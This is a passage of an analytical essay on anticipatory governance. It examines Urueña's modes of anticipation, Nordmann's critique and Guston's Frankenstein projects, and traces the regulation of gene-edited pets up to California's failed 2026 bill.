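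Urueña turned these replies into a classification. In every kind of anticipation somebody constructs a scenario, and people engage with it, draw something from it and act on what they have drawn. The four modes differ mainly in how people treat the scenario. Take the farmers who might spread engineered microbes on their fields:

- In the predictivist mode, analysts forecast how many farmers will do it, and officials plan for that number.
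- In the strategic mode, officials choose a target, such as no accidental releases by a certain year, and work out the steps towards it.
- In the exploratory mode, farmers, ecologists and residents develop several ways things might go, in order to learn from the differences.
- In the critical-hermeneutic mode, which takes its name from the interpretation of texts, people ask who is promoting the picture of microbe-treated fields, what those promoters assume and what they stand to gain.

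Urueña tests the last three against Nordmann's objections that talk of the future makes one imagined outcome look inevitable, distracts from the present, and creates an illusion of control. He concedes that prediction is open to all these objections, but points out that Guston and his colleagues had explicitly rejected prediction. The results are outlined below.

| Mode | Makes one future look inevitable? | Distracts from the present? | Creates an illusion of control? |
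|---|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic | Hard to avoid, since planners must fix a target | Partly, since planners may notice only what affects the target | Yes, if they treat the plan as a guarantee |
| Exploratory | Less, if the scenarios differ enough | Depends on how the group argues about plausibility | Less likely |
| Critical-hermeneutic | No | No | No |

Urueña concludes that the objections are reasons to anticipate better, beginning with the critical-hermeneutic mode. The classification is useful, but its best result depends partly on how Urueña defines anticipation. Urueña counts vision assessment as a form of anticipation, whereas Nordmann had recommended it since 2007 as an alternative to speculating about the future. The critical-hermeneutic mode also avoids the objections because the people using it make no claims about what could happen. They may learn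 a great deal about the companies that sell engineered microbes, but to learn which organisms the regional laboratory should be able to identify, they need exploratory scenarios, to which Nordmann's objections still partly apply.

### Which objections apply to Guston

The charge that speculation makes one future look inevitable applies mainly to prediction, because a center that works with several divergent scenarios does not treat any of them as inevitable. But all of its scenarios may be about the same technology. Urueña notes that scholars who get involved early in a much-hyped field benefit from the hype that made the field seem worth governing. Guston's center existed because Congress had decided that nanotechnology was important, and its staff had little reason to imagine a future in which it was unimportant.

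Guston is more open to Nordmann's criticism about control than his defenders admit. His scenarios do not promise mastery, and people who expect to be surprised need a capacity to respond. But he wanted society to manage emerging technologies while it still could, and he compared anticipation to planning wars. Nordmann is right that such language suggests society can steer technology. His objection applies to Guston's ambition rather than his methods, though, since a town can rehearse for a spill of engineered microbes without believing that it directs the biotechnology industry.

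The objection about distraction applies most directly, because it holds even if every scenario is well made and nobody believes any of them. Time and money spent on scenarios are not available for other work. When money was short, the Arizona center kept its work on foresight and dropped environmental health and safety. The toxicity of nanoparticles was the one issue Nordmann had singled out in 2007 as a genuine, existing problem of nanotechnology that needed attention. Other laboratories could take up the toxicity research, so the center's choice may have done little harm, but a small regional government with a single budget might have nobody else to do such work.

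## Creativity and responsibility after the chapter, 2014 to 2026

Guston's next large project on creativity and responsibility was about Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose bicentennial Arizona State University wanted to mark. From March 2014 to February 2015, Guston and his colleague Ed Finn led a workshop project there with $49,997 from the National Science Foundation. According to InformalScience, a website on science education outside school, one of their questions was how to understand "the broad relationship between creativity and responsibility", and another was how attitudes had changed since Shelley's day, when people could watch public demonstrations of electricity on dead animals. Many people now frown on classroom dissection but celebrate the new organisms that teams build for an international synthetic biology competition.

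Scientists, artists, scholars and staff from two science museums began planning exhibits, writing contests and performances for the bicentennial of *Frankenstein*. In *Frankenstein Bicentennial*, CSPO, Guston's policy center at the university, hoped that storytelling and art would "shape processes of innovation". It also wanted to use the anniversary to unveil new marvels, especially in synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. These aims can conflict, because organizers who need marvels to display have less reason to question whether they should have been made.

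### What a novel can do that a forecast cannot

An analyst asked to forecast Victor Frankenstein's experiment could estimate the chance that the creature would live, and perhaps that it would kill someone. But Shelley's readers also learn that Victor is revolted by his success and runs away. The creature learns to speak, looks for company, and turns violent after people repeatedly drive him off. Briggle's *Womb and Doom* (2018) cites Jill Lepore's observation that Shelley slowly shifts readers' sympathy from the maker to the creature. By the end, readers may suspect that the same disgust they first felt toward the creature helped make him violent.

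A novelist can put people's values under strain and let readers find out whether they still hold them, whereas a forecaster usually takes those values as given and asks what will happen. *Frankenstein* also works even if no one believes that scientists will one day revive corpses, so it avoids the mistake Nordmann saw in speculative ethics. But Shelley decided how the villagers would treat the creature. Another writer could have given him a kind foster family, and a regulator couldn't learn from either book which outcome was more likely.

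*Stitching Together Creativity and Responsibility* (Halpern, Sadowski and colleagues, 2016), which Guston wrote with four coauthors, reads *Frankenstein* as an "object of care" from the viewpoints of literature, feminist studies, and science and technology studies. In this reading, the novel is about caring, or failing to care, for what one has made, rather than a warning about scientific arrogance. If Victor's sin was arrogance, a parent should refuse a child's request for a puddle gator, but if it was neglect, the parent has to ask who will feed the animal for decades, which vet will treat it, and where it will go when the child leaves home.

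The coauthors also hoped that a book each field can use in its own way would help scholars from different fields talk to one another. Their three short readings illustrate the idea. Testing it would require following scientists and humanists who had read the novel together to see whether they later worked differently.

In 2017, Guston, Finn and Jason Scott Robert published *Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers and Creators of All Kinds*, with hundreds of notes, seven essays and a set of discussion questions. One of Guston's notes discusses a claim in the novel that the labors of genius, however misdirected, nearly always benefit humanity in the end. Guston draws attention to the "presumed certainty" of that benefit. According to Briggle, several contributors hold that Victor was wrong to abandon the creature, not to make it. On this view, creators remain responsible for their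 work long after finishing it.

Briggle, a philosopher, doubts that one person can carry that responsibility today. He disagrees with the novelist Cory Doctorow, who tells aspiring scientists and engineers in one of the essays that what they make is up to them. Briggle argues that funders have their own agendas, promotion depends on publications, and thousands of specialists each contribute a small part of a modern device. Nobody can stop a dangerous development by closing one laboratory, as someone might have closed Victor's. Blame is also hard to trace. If a troll uses a machine-learning program to fake a president's declaration of war, the programmer may share the guilt, but that programmer relied on other people's work, which relied on earlier work.

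This objection is sound, but it applies more to the choice of novel than to anticipatory governance, which Guston designed as a capacity of a whole society. A story about a solitary inventor is a poor guide to the decisions of funders and companies. Such a story may still affect individual readers, and Briggle reviews the edition favorably. He applauds the notes for slowing readers down and hopes that scientists and engineers will slow down in their work too, though he has no evidence that any have.

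### Embryos, genomes and engineering classrooms

Guston's later work on biotechnology dealt directly with the institutions that Briggle had found missing from the novel. *Amplifying the Call for Anticipatory Governance* (Nelson, Selin and colleagues, 2021), a commentary with Guston as fourth author, discussed iBlastoids, clusters of human cells that resemble an early embryo. Three other scholars had argued that unexpected discoveries of this kind fall into an "institutional void" and called for more anticipation and public deliberation to prepare for them.

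Nelson and colleagues welcomed the call but denied that there was a void. Patent law, markets, funders' goals and cultural values already do much to determine what becomes of such discoveries. "Discovery may be serendipitous; search and utilization are not," they wrote. Even when nobody can be sure what a dish of cells will do, people can find out who is paying for the experiment, what the funder hopes to cure or sell, and who will own the results. Nelson and colleagues want the public to help decide who does such research, for what purposes and within what limits.

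Nelson and colleagues cite American focus groups on human genome editing. The participants were less concerned with how to classify the research than with its likely result, which they expected to be treatments that most people could not afford. This is good evidence that lay people ask questions that a debate about the status of embryos leaves out. But the commentary is a short argument, and Nelson and colleagues did not measure whether asking such questions changes what laboratories do. They also allow some prediction, calling it "entirely feasible" to foresee plausible social outcomes from knowledge of the institutions involved. Such predictions are safer than guesses about experimental results, but they can still be wrong.

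"Governing with Public Engagement: An Anticipatory Approach to Human Genome Editing" (2024) is a fifteen-author article that Guston lists among his publications. As its title indicates, it proposes making public engagement part of governing the technology and starting early. The proposal will have worked if what the public says changes a decision by a regulator, funder or company. Little time remains for early engagement. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in human embryos outweigh the risks.

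Under a 2023 proposal, engineering students would learn responsible anticipation as a way of framing problems, with humility about what anyone can know. The proposal draws partly on disability studies. For example, students asked to design a wheelchair that climbs stairs might first ask wheelchair users what they need, and learn that they would rather have a ramp. Ethics can then lead to new designs as well as rule out bad ones, which is close to the link between creativity and responsibility in Guston's subtitle. The argument is conceptual and includes no classroom results, but it would be easier to test than most other work in this field. A university could give the same brief to two classes, only one of which had taken the course, and ask the intended users to judge the designs without knowing which class had produced them.

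The field is not best known for such tests. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the Journal of Responsible Innovation, which Guston helped to launch in 2014. They sorted the articles by style of scholarship, from theory to hands-on work with researchers. The review shows how varied the field has become, but it was not designed in a way that could show whether any technology turned out better. Guston and his ten co-authors endorse Urueña's advice to "minimise the uncritical reification of futures", that is, to avoid treating imagined futures as real things. Nordmann had been making much the same complaint since 2007.

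### The engineered pet comes closer

In August 2013, a few months after Guston's chapter appeared, researchers in Istanbul announced a litter of eight rabbits, two of which glowed green under black light. The researchers had injected the embryos with jellyfish DNA, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *Glowing green rabbits product of international collaboration* (2013). The rabbits were laboratory animals and were not for sale.

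In 2015, the bioethicists Hank Greely and Alta Charo warned that people might use gene editing to make novelty animals. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, had made such editing much easier. Scientists were debating its use on humans, but Greely and Charo pointed out that humans breed slowly, can hire lawyers, and have many rules protecting them, while frivolous uses on animals might face little scrutiny. In passages quoted by Motherboard, they asked why people should not expect dwarf elephants, giant guinea pigs, or a billionaire who gives his 12-year-old daughter a real unicorn.

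Greely and Charo thought physics and biology would almost certainly rule out dragons that fly or breathe fire, but not a very large reptile with wings it could flap. They also worried about regulation. Three federal agencies had some claim to regulate engineered mosquitoes, under laws written for other purposes, and a stranger animal might fall outside the authority of all three. They offered no solution and asked for policy analysis.

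The warning eventually applied to a real company, the Los Angeles Project. Josie Zayner, a biophysicist known for experimenting on herself, and the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded it to sell engineered animals as pets. "I want to build a unicorn," Tie said in Pirate Wires' *Harnessing the Breath of Life* (2025). According to Core Memory's *Glow in the Dark Bunnies Coming to a Pet Store Near You*, the company began in Austin, Texas, in January 2024 and grew to about five people. They practiced on fish, frogs and axolotls, then started on rabbits in early 2025. Zayner expected to implant the first engineered embryos within about a month, and promised glowing, hypoallergenic rabbits first and antlers by the end of the year.

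The company's known results are fluorescent tadpoles and rabbit embryos with an added gene for the glowing protein. In September 2026, *How California Just Cleared the Way* (Prada, 2026) still described the rabbits as plans, and the company does not appear to have announced a birth or a sale. Tie now runs Origin Genomics, the embryo-editing company. Zayner had told Core Memory that the goal was to engineer animals "and then eventually humans", so asking the founders what they wanted, as Nelson and colleagues recommend, would have given some warning of this move.

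Another company, Kindred Companion Sciences, has got further with a more modest aim. It switched off the main allergy-causing gene in dog cells and used them to produce two beagles, born in September 2024. ABC News' *Gene-edited beagles may offer a future option for people with dog allergies* (2026) reports that extracts from the dogs caused no skin reaction in Matt Walker, one of their creators, who is allergic to dogs. Dogs like these are still years from being sold as pets.

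Guston used the phrase "The Insufficiency of Cool" in the title of a 2016 lecture on synthetic biology at Fondazione Bassetti and as the title of a 2017 essay. The phrase presumably means that an exciting idea needs a better justification than excitement. Zayner offers one in Freethink's *We're able to create new creatures through gene editing. What's stopping us?* She argues that people already breed animals for food and companionship, that evolution has left them with genetic faults, and that people have a moral obligation to build better life. This is a fair case for curing inherited disease in dogs, but it does little to justify giving an animal a horn.

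### Which rules would apply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates deliberate changes to animals' genomes. Under guidance completed in 2024 and 2025, it sorts heritable changes into three risk categories. Covington's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Its Approval Process for Intentional Genomic Alterations* (2025) explains that developers need approval for the riskiest changes, but the agency may let them market some others without it. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the FDA had taken little action on engineered animals made solely for consumers. A company that wanted to sell a glowing rabbit would therefore be subject to federal rules with few precedents for how they apply.

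The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ethics Over Aesthetics Act* (2026) describes a bill that would have gone further by banning the sale of pets with cosmetic traits from foreign genes, with a penalty of at least $5,000 for each animal. Supporters feared unknown health effects and more unwanted animals in crowded shelters. The bill exempted changes made only for the animal's health, hypoallergenic traits that did not affect its natural functions, and fluorescent aquarium fish, which shops had sold since 2003. The Assembly passed the bill 73 to 0, but it died in August 2026 in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which said that challenges to the penalties could be expensive for the courts. The bill's author, Leticia Castillo, says she is "not done fighting" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

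The puddle gator would have been a useful test of this bill. The ban covered reptiles, but only those with an inserted foreign gene. A company that kept an alligator small by switching off one of its own growth genes, as Kindred switched off a gene in its beagles, would apparently have avoided the ban. Lawmakers who had worked through the child's request could have found that gap without knowing whether anyone would ever make the animal. The best reason to take a fanciful request seriously is that it is specific enough to reveal problems that a general discussion of "designer pets" misses.

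The startup is not proof that Guston's approach works. Engineered fish were already on sale, so imagining other engineered pets did not take much foresight. Anyone who produces many scenarios will also get some right by luck, and people will remember only those. If 100 scenarios each have an independent 2 percent chance of resembling a later event, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent.

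Guston was recommending preparation, so the question is whether scholars made anyone readier for engineered pets by imagining them. California's experience suggests they did not. The committee's staff traced the issue to a February 2025 Wired article about the Los Angeles Project and cited neither Guston nor Greely and Charo. A stronger test would compare states that had rehearsed such cases with states that had not, to see which found the gaps in their laws before a company did.
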